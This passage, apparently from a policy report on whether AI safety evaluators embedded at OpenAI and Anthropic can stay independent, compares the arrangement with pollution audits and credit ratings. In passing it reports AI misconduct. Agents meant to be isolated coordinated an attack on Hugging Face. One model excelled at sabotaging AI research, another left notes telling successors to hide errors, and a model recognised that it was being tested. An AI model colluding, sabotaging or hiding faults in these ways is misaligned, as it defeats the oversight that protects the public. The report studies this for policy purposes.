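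### Four agreements in November

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce were already well known as evaluators. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs.

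| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's policy on risk assessments | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
| OpenAI approves the staff | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Scope | Four questions about covert subversion; six people for four months | One training run; a wider study of monitoring is not yet settled | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
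| Interviews | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Not on the published list of access | Researchers OpenAI approves | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction right | Yes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Yes, for intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Unreleased models | Selected models and copies saved during training | Copies saved during the one run | At least one, but Transluce can't publish those results | Internal models and training runs |
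| Appeal | OpenAI's general dispute process | OpenAI's general dispute process | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | OpenAI's general dispute process |

Developers may approve assessors' staff more often than the table suggests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.

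Goodfire differs from the other firms in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although it will also publish some of what it learns. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The AI newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is mostly for the client, whereas an assessor is supposed to produce a judgement that outsiders can rely on.

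The most useful change since 2025 is that evaluators can now describe the restrictions placed on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can explain how the gap affects its conclusions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the refusals mattered. It will also record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for evaluators.

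Transluce also has the clearest route of appeal. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, which is a real safeguard because someone outside management will know what the public version left out. But the Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI, so the committee isn't neutral, and Transluce can't take the dispute to a regulator.

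### What the restrictions can hide

Apollo's staff may talk only to employees OpenAI has selected. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Suppose 200 people work on a model and 20 of them know that their team skipped a safety check. If Apollo interviewed 20 people at random, it would have a nearly 90 percent chance of reaching at least one who knew. If OpenAI picks the 20, the chance could be zero, even if nobody lies. A manager might choose the most senior people, who are often the last to hear about a shortcut. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, but assessors first need to know whom to ask for.

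Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a weekend, Apollo would need either the logs or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for gossip, but it gives OpenAI some say over the evidence that interviews are best at producing.

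OpenAI now has more to lose from such evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in the week of the announcement over what he called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents. A company facing such a lawsuit would be careful about what its employees confirm to outsiders, even if its safety work were excellent.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models may matter more than either of these rules. Suppose a released model deceives its users in 3 percent of tests, and an internal one in 12 percent. Transluce can publish only the first number, so readers such as customers and legislators will take 3 percent as a fair picture of OpenAI's models, though the board committee will know it isn't.

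Some of the worst dangers may also first appear in internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might sabotage its successor or run unsupervised inside the company long before the public can use it. Apollo adds that the risk often depends on how a company supervises a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

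OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data simply because they might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is welcome but hard to enforce. If a training method taught a model to conceal its mistakes, a description of the method would embarrass OpenAI but also interest its competitors, so OpenAI could cite intellectual property as its reason for withholding it.

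Developers have good reasons to control access. CNA also reports that they worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. There have been security incidents during outside tests, and OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on the scope of tests and when it lets evaluators lower a model's safeguards or connect it to the internet. These concerns justify background checks, escorts and locked-down devices. They are a much weaker reason for developers to choose which employees evaluators interview, since an employee who knows about a skipped check already has that information.

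According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it. Without a firm deadline, though, a developer could delay a report until it had released or replaced the model.

An evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on a developer's money. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, report that some agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to test on a single set of hacking tasks. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing. That seems reasonable when the models run only on OpenAI's machines, but an evaluator that can't buy more computing can't decide for itself to test more thoroughly.

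### "Employee-like access" and the dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The November agreements don't provide it. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the NPR story that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to interview staff.

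In October, METR had proposed a much broader assessment of how a developer's models might misbehave, in which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR is narrower. thezvi points out that none of the four agreements covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

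OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also describes the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which commits it to much less than Altman promised.

A company that has never let outsiders work on its most sensitive models might reasonably start with six people and a short list. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details. But Altman didn't describe his promise as a distant goal, and the critics are right that OpenAI hasn't kept it. The 2027 agreements will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions, because inexperience will be a poor explanation if they still exclude Slack and let OpenAI choose the interviewees.

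In October 2026, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since criticized the terms of the agreements, which they think make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said no colleague he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more.

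Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom. Any company might dismiss someone who gave away trade secrets, and people who have just lost their jobs are unlikely to be neutral about their former employer. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, an engineer whom OpenAI selects for an interview with Apollo will know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information with outsiders, and will probably say less.

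### Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic has chosen almost the opposite arrangement. It will pay Accenture directly to put evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company plans to invest at least $1 billion.

Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, the company it will assess. In December 2025 the two set up a joint group to sell AI services to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's model, Claude. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The partnership also appears to break the September letter's condition about other commercial business with developers.

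Accenture could easily survive losing the contract. Anthropic expects to spend $200 million a year on it for five years, which is around 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. An evaluator of METR's size could come to depend entirely on a contract like this. But a small share of revenue is not much protection against a conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million, less than 1 percent of the accounting firm's worldwide revenue. The partners who handled Enron had far more to lose than the firm did, and the same could be true of the people at Accenture who run the Anthropic account.

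Accenture can also supply more people than any non-profit can, and five years inside a company should teach its staff things that Transluce can't learn in six weeks. But they may not feel free to use that knowledge if Anthropic can cancel the contract at any time, because a bad report could cost Accenture the remaining years of fees. The length of the contract protects the evaluators if Anthropic must keep paying whatever they find.

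It isn't obvious which arrangement is worse. OpenAI has chosen mostly specialists, at least two of whom take no fee, and lets them see a limited part of the company for a short time. Anthropic has hired a firm with a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. An evaluator that was funded the way Transluce is and worked inside the company for several years would be better than either.

### When evaluators have been critical

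Despite these pressures, some evaluators have published findings critical of developers. METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic assessed the danger from its own models, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true. Even so, an evaluator worried about being invited back would be tempted to leave out this kind of criticism.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was a more public test. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, and METR took no payment. Their August report described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

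The inquiry was small for such a large incident. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. These weaknesses don't suggest bias, but they could still have favoured OpenAI, because honest mistakes in AI testing tend to favour the developer.

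Hugging Face had also disclosed the attack before the inquiry began. The public already knew that something had gone badly wrong, so METR could be critical without surprising anyone, and a soft report would have damaged METR's reputation. Revealing a serious failure that nobody outside the company had heard of would take more courage. The flaws that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring are closer to that kind of failure, although the public saw only the summary.

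OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November, after METR's critical report in August and less than a month after METR and Redwood had published their summary of the monitoring flaws. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear that harsh evaluators lose access. But METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, and OpenAI agreed only to a study of one training run. Time and security may explain the narrower scope, but a company that wanted to be associated with METR while avoiding another report like the one in August would have made the same offer.

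Apollo Research has a similar record. Its *Scheming research* lists its findings for each model it tested. Apollo reported that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It then found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores that beat the human comparison. OpenAI still chose Apollo for one of the November agreements.

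In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's account of the model, Claude often said during testing that it was being tested, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much without many more experiments. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have reported that it had seen nothing alarming and left out the doubt. Refusing to give a verdict is one of the few things a cautious evaluator can do without harming the public, provided the developer discloses the refusal.

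OpenAI has also published unflattering findings of its own, including that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Developers evidently don't suppress all such findings, but they can choose which ones to reveal and how to describe them.

### When developers have influenced results

Two recent episodes are less reassuring. In late 2024 the research organization Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. No earlier model had solved more than about 2 percent. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

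OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Its contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see, to check whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

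This was a serious failure of disclosure, and many readers concluded that the score was worthless. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10 percent, far below the one OpenAI, its funder, had advertised. The gap doesn't show that anyone cheated, because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model. But Epoch's decision to publish the lower score suggests that it was reporting results honestly. Although the contract had hidden the relationship, no one has shown that it changed the scores.

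The other episode involves no fee. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and developers often advertise their rank on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

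This is rating shopping with a single assessor. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions weren't identical, so the one with the highest score was probably better than most, and the true bias would be smaller. More votes for each version would also reduce the bias by making the random errors smaller.

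Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. The website's operators replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that this wasn't unfair to those who submitted fewer. But even if every developer could test 27 versions, all the published scores would be too high, and readers couldn't tell by how much without seeing the hidden scores.

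### Why nobody can measure the bias yet

These cases don't show how often evaluators go easy on developers, because whether the public hears about an evaluation depends partly on its result. A harsh report makes the news, but if an evaluator drops a finding to keep its access, the public learns of it only if someone leaks it.

Suppose ten evaluations have been published and there is no sign that anyone suppressed a finding. This record would be fairly comforting if suppression always came to light. But if outsiders discover only one case in five, there would be an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of seeing no sign of suppression even if all ten evaluators had suppressed something.

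METR's conduct also can't show how payment affects evaluators, since METR refuses payment. If METR is tougher than a paid evaluator, the reason could be its donors, staff, reputation or the parts of the company it was allowed to see. Evaluators also test different models in different ways, so a milder report might describe a safer model.

OpenAI already has some of the missing evidence. It has the full 61-page report on its monitoring system, and the board's safety committee will receive Transluce's report without redactions. A regulator who could read the full and published versions of many such reports could count what was removed. It would need to compare findings that are equally sensitive, because the most serious findings are often the most dangerous to publish. If developers let evaluators publish 80 percent of reassuring facts but only 50 percent of equally sensitive damaging ones,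 security concerns couldn't explain the difference.

The same comparison would work for access. Transluce plans to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers. A few dozen such lists would show whether developers refuse more often when granting a request might embarrass them. One list won't be enough, particularly since an evaluator may not ask for things it expects the developer to refuse.

Neither comparison would show whether an evaluator had softened its own draft before the developer saw it. Detecting that would require a second evaluator with the same access to the same model and no prospect of being invited back. The study would also need many cases. If independent evaluators reported 60 percent of serious weaknesses and dependent ones reported 40 percent, it would need about 100 weaknesses in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

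The first public data will arrive slowly, because Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027 at the earliest and Apollo's four months can't end before March. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore what they find. When its four months end, Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. Those lists should give readers some idea of whether access was the problem at OpenAI.

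## Does it help when someone else chooses and pays the assessor?

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause serious pollution to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. In 2009 the state's regulator let four economists change who chose and paid the auditors at about half the plants in two industrial regions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, the most direct test so far of whether assessors become more honest when the assessed firm no longer hires them. Such tests are rare because firms almost always hire their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no other audit market where they didn't.

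Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's readings. The system otherwise looked strict. Auditors visited each plant three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. The board also punished polluters, cutting off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

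Audit prices were so low that they suggested many readings were invented. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people on both sides of the business said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, which was too little to cover taking and analysing all the samples.

### How the experiment worked

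The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.

Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In these back-checks, they measured the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they didn't compete with the auditors they checked.

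In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings. In the second, they tied each auditor's pay to how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

### More honest reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, so the plants passed with readings that looked plausible.

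| Boiler soot and dust | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hired the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

When plants hired their own auditors, the auditors wrongly passed 29 percent of readings across all the pollutants. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39 and 14 percent in the table shows.

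Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could check whether the new system had just attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers assigned it to a plant than when the plant hired it. This strongly supports the view that whoever chooses and pays the assessor influences the verdict, because the auditors and their training were the same in both cases.

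### Less pollution, mostly from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives a single figure of 28 percent for air and water together in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which does not show this difference.

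The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants that stayed under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could also be due to chance.

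The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the board was most likely to penalize them. When its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10 percent of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. So an honest report changed little at a plant that had no penalty to fear. Honest AI evaluators would face the same problem under a law like the FRONTIER Act, which sets no fine for inadequate safeguards.

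Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost $1,300 more per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them made auditors more honest. Testing each one separately would have needed many more plants. The auditors in the new system also received nearly twice the usual fee, and some may have reported more accurate figures because they could now afford to take samples. But the higher fee can't be the whole explanation, since an auditor could have kept the extra 21,000 rupees and gone on inventing numbers, while doing the work properly would have cost about 26,000 rupees more than before.

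Some separate evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. At plants in the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. It did not jump at the other plants. Back-checks may also have worked on their own, because auditors who had recently seen one at an old-system plant became more accurate at those plants. Neither comparison was part of the random design, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

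Duflo and colleagues think that the changes work only in combination. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with back-checks. If the regulator chose the auditors but never checked their work, they could skip the sampling or take a bribe. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having an outsider do all three things: pick the assessor, pay enough for proper work and check the results. It is much weaker evidence for only moving the money into a pool.

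The regulator approved the new rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns auditors across the state at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who gets which plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. Gujarat has adopted something close to the arrangement that Brundage raised for AI, in which the audited company pays the auditor but can't choose it. J-PAL describes the change but gives no new measurements of accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had warned that back-checkers might collude with auditors over time.

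In August 2025 India's government issued national rules that also assign environmental auditors at random. According to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, nobody has to publish the audit, and a government officer's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's. The officer must give written reasons and get a senior official's approval, but a factory that can't influence its auditor may still try to influence the officer.

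### The ratings board that the SEC never created

American legislators came close to a similar reform for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to create a Credit Rating Agency Board. A bank that wanted to sell a structured security would have had to get its first rating from an agency that the board picked, perhaps by lottery or rotation. Representatives of investors would have held most of the board's seats. The bank would still have paid for the rating and could have bought others as well.

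Franken's board would have stopped bankers from escaping a strict agency, as one banker did when Eric Kolchinsky of Moody's refused his deal. But it wouldn't have corrected a mistake that every agency made. If they had all underestimated how far house prices could fall, a lottery would have picked an agency with the wrong model every time.

The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with section 939F, which required the SEC to study whether a public or private body could assign agencies to structured securities, and to report to Congress within 24 months. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system by rule, "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" (U.S. Code, 2010). Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes the section as essentially requiring the new system, but the law set no deadline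 for the rule, so a regulator that wasn't convinced could put off the decision indefinitely.

The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* came out in December 2012, five months late. SEC staff wrote it, and the Commission expressed no view on the findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the report considered having the SEC assign agencies, finding other ways to pay them, or changing an existing programme that lets agencies the issuer hasn't hired see the issuer's data and publish their own ratings. The staff recommended a public discussion as the next step, and the SEC held one on 14 May 2013.

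The objections to a board were serious. An agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve its methods. Investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved, which would strengthen the regulatory licence that Congress was trying to weaken. The board would also have to decide which agencies were good enough to rate complicated securities, years before defaults could show whether it was right. Giving more work to agencies with better records could have partly restored the incentive to improve, but it would have made judging the agencies even harder.

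Nobody tried a board, so none of this proves that one would have failed. Bush blames the SEC for not acting and still favours an improved version of Franken's proposal. The market for new mortgage securities without government backing had nearly disappeared by 2012, so the SEC was under less pressure to act than it would have been in a boom.

### Insurance regulators hire their own forecasters

At the end of 2009, the national association of state insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against mortgage securities without government backing. Instead, it hired PIMCO, a large bond investor, to estimate the losses on each home-loan security, and later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. The banks that had issued the securities did not choose or pay either firm.

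A regulator can hire an independent forecaster and still write a lenient rule for using the forecast. The new rule compared the expected loss with the security's value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose a security with a face value of $100 will probably pay back $80. An insurer that values it at $100 would probably lose $20 and must hold capital against that loss. An insurer that has already written it down to $75 has no expected loss, so it needs very little capital, even though the security could still pay back only $50 in a bad recession.

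The economists Becker, Opp and Saidi found that the reform in effect removed the capital that insurers had held against unexpected losses on mortgage securities. Insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded investments, especially when they were short of capital. They also bought more of the risky new mortgage securities. Critics pointed out that PIMCO and BlackRock, which made the forecasts, had interests of their own because they were big investors in the same market.

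The issuer lost its influence over the assessment, but insurers wanted low capital requirements and could still influence the regulators, who decided what the assessment was used for. Changing who hired the assessor moved some of the pressure for leniency onto those regulators.

### A levy that pays for the inspectors

In the United States, a compulsory levy pays for the oversight of company auditors, but each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and can fine them. Listed companies and securities dealers fund the board through a yearly fee, which is higher for larger ones.

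The levy therefore funds something like the back-checks in Gujarat, but without the random assignment of auditors. The companies that pay it can't withhold it after a harsh inspection. But we can't learn from it whether auditors would do better if someone else hired them. The PCAOB pools only the cost of supervision, which matters when people cite it as a model of pooled funding for AI. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and that Congress didn't adopt even this smaller change.

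Legislators can also change or repeal a levy set by law. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and must approve its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, so the levy continued into 2026.

### A pool for AI evaluators

The Gujarat package could be adapted to AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that six frontier developers together spend $100 billion a year on computing, and a law makes each of them pay 0.2 percent of its spending into a pool. That raises $200 million. A public body outside the developers' control orders 20 evaluations a year at a fixed fee of $7 million each, or $140 million in total. It assigns each evaluation by lottery to one of five qualified evaluators, who may not take any other money from a developer.

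If a developer hired an evaluator directly for five years at the same fee, a harsh report in the first year would put the remaining $28 million at risk. In the pool, the evaluator's chance of winning the next lottery doesn't depend on how harsh its last report was. The criticized developer can't reduce its levy, because the levy depends only on its spending.

The pool doesn't remove the temptation to cut corners. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $7 million and a quick, careless one costs $3 million. The evaluator's fee is the same either way, so the careless job saves it $4 million, and a developer that wants to avoid trouble won't complain. Even a non-profit, which has no shareholders, might want to spend the savings on research that interests it more.

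Back-checks can make carelessness unprofitable if there are enough of them. Suppose a back-check has a 75 percent chance of exposing careless work, and an evaluator excluded from the pool as a result loses future income worth $20 million. If the body checks a fifth of the evaluations, the chance of exposure is 15 percent and the expected loss is $3 million, which is less than the $4 million the evaluator saves by being careless. If the body checks two-fifths, the expected loss rises to $6 million, which is more than the saving.

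| Arrangement | Fees at risk after a harsh report | Saved by careless testing | Expected loss from careless testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays, no back-checks | $28 million | $4 million | Close to zero |
| Pool assigns and pays, no back-checks | None | $4 million | Close to zero |
| Pool assigns and pays, one in five checked | None | $4 million | $3 million |
| Pool assigns and pays, two in five checked | None | $4 million | $6 million |

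Eight back-checks at $3.5 million each would cost $28 million and leave $32 million for developing new tests and running the body. In Gujarat, checking only a fifth of readings worked well, but a pollution reading is much easier to repeat than an AI evaluation. A back-checker might use different instructions or tools from the original evaluator and reach a different answer even if both were careful. If back-checks exposed careless work only 30 percent of the time, checking two-fifths of evaluations would give a careless evaluator an expected loss of $2.4 million, and careless work would again be profitable.

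The pool's evaluators would also need a legal right to access unreleased models and internal records, or developers could still punish harsh evaluators by showing them less.

### Keeping a reward for better tests

Scholl argues that compulsory random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to push private evaluators to improve their tests. If each of the five evaluators gets an average of four assignments a year by chance, it earns $28 million whether or not it invents anything. This objection is correct for a lottery with equal odds.

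But a lottery doesn't need equal odds. If the pool gives each of the two evaluators with the best records twice the chance of each of the other three, those two will average $40 million a year each and the others $20 million each. That is a large reward for better testing, and developers have no say in who gets it. The bonuses in Gujarat worked on the same principle. Scholl himself expects competition for developers' business to lower standards, so most of the competition that a lottery removes is harmful.

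Measuring which evaluator tests best is difficult. Gujarat paid auditors for agreeing with a second reading, which makes sense when both sides use the same method on the same chimney. But suppose an evaluator invents a better way of drawing out a model's abilities and finds that the model can break into a network on 40 percent of attempts, while a back-checker using ordinary methods gets 15 percent. If the pool rewarded agreement, it would penalize the better evaluator, and evaluators would soon learn to use the same tests as everyone else.

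The pool should instead ask the back-checker to repeat the evaluator's procedure. If the model breaks in again, the evaluator gets credit for a confirmed danger. If the back-checker finds a danger the evaluator missed, the evaluator loses credit. This would reward invention, but it would also give evaluators a reason to report many small, easily confirmed weaknesses and neglect a serious one that takes months to find. The body would need expert staff to judge how important each finding was. Scholl's objection is therefore best understood as a warning that the pool would be hard to run, and it doesn't justify leaving the choice to developers.

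### Too few evaluators

A lottery works less well when few evaluators can do the job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. In the AI example, perhaps only two of the five evaluators could test for biological weapons risks. A developer would then have an even chance of guessing which one it would get. If staff at one of them had close friends or partners at the developer, only the other could take the work, and the assignment would no longer be random.

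Back-checks also become less reliable when there are few qualified evaluators. If only two can test AI models for biological weapons risks, they will keep checking each other, and both will soon learn that it benefits them to be lenient. Gujarat avoided this by using colleges that never competed for the same plants. For AI, government testers such as the British institute could do the back-checks and leave the main evaluations to private groups.

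A pool could also increase the supply of evaluators. A new group would know the fee and wouldn't have to win over a developer to get its first job. But evaluators would still take years to train, so the pool should probably start with a few kinds of test that several of them can already run. If all work were assigned at random from the start, some evaluators would get work they don't understand, and developers would quickly publicize the evaluators' mistakes.

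### Secrets and learning time

With a lottery, more evaluators could carry a developer's secrets to its rivals. If a developer faces four evaluations a year and the lottery picks separately from the same five evaluators each time, about three different evaluators will see inside the company each year, on average. A developer that hires its own evaluator can use the same one for all four.

Separate draws are also wasteful, because each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems from the start. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields such as accounting, where it takes time to learn about a client. The AI pool could assign one evaluator to a developer for two years, then exclude that evaluator from the next draw. Fewer people would see the developer's secrets, and the evaluator would have time to find problems that someone on a shorter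 assignment would miss.

A longer assignment brings back some of the risk of familiarity, but the evaluator would have no contract to win when it ended, and the next evaluator might find what the first had missed. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator on security grounds, as long as the body decides whether the objection is sound. If developers could reject evaluators freely, they could keep doing so until the lottery produced a lenient one.

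### Who controls the pool

Companies that pay into a pool will try to influence how it spends their money, and they can weaken evaluations without interfering with any verdict. They could ask the body to cut the fee from $7 million to $3 million, citing efficiency. Every evaluator would then have to do the quick, careless job, much as auditors in Gujarat did when plants paid too little for real samples. In the example, cutting the back-checks from eight to four would make careless work profitable, even though it would look like another modest saving.

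The law that creates the pool should therefore protect the fee and the number of back-checks as well as the verdicts. It could require an independent estimate of what a proper evaluation costs and published figures on how often back-checks contradict the evaluators. Franken's proposal gave most of the seats on the ratings board to investors, who would lose money from an inflated rating. AI has no equally obvious group, because the people a dangerous model might harm include many who have never used one. Insurers that cover AI accidents would be good candidates for some seats, since a missed danger could cost them money. Large business customers would be less reliable, because they may prefer a cheaper model to a safer one.

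Government control has its own risk, as the insurance reform showed. Officials could set a low bar for passing while every evaluator remained formally independent. The developers could also lobby the legislature to abolish the pool, and they would have more reason to do so if its evaluators were finding serious problems.

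## Do rules work when the assessed firm still pays?

After the SEC shelved a proposed ratings board, issuers went on choosing and paying their agencies. Lawmakers in America and Europe tried to limit the damage from this conflict of interest with rules about data, staff, contracts and lawsuits. Most of these rules are more than ten years old, so their results are visible. Several closely resemble the standards that AI evaluators are writing for themselves.

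### Data for the agencies that lost the deal

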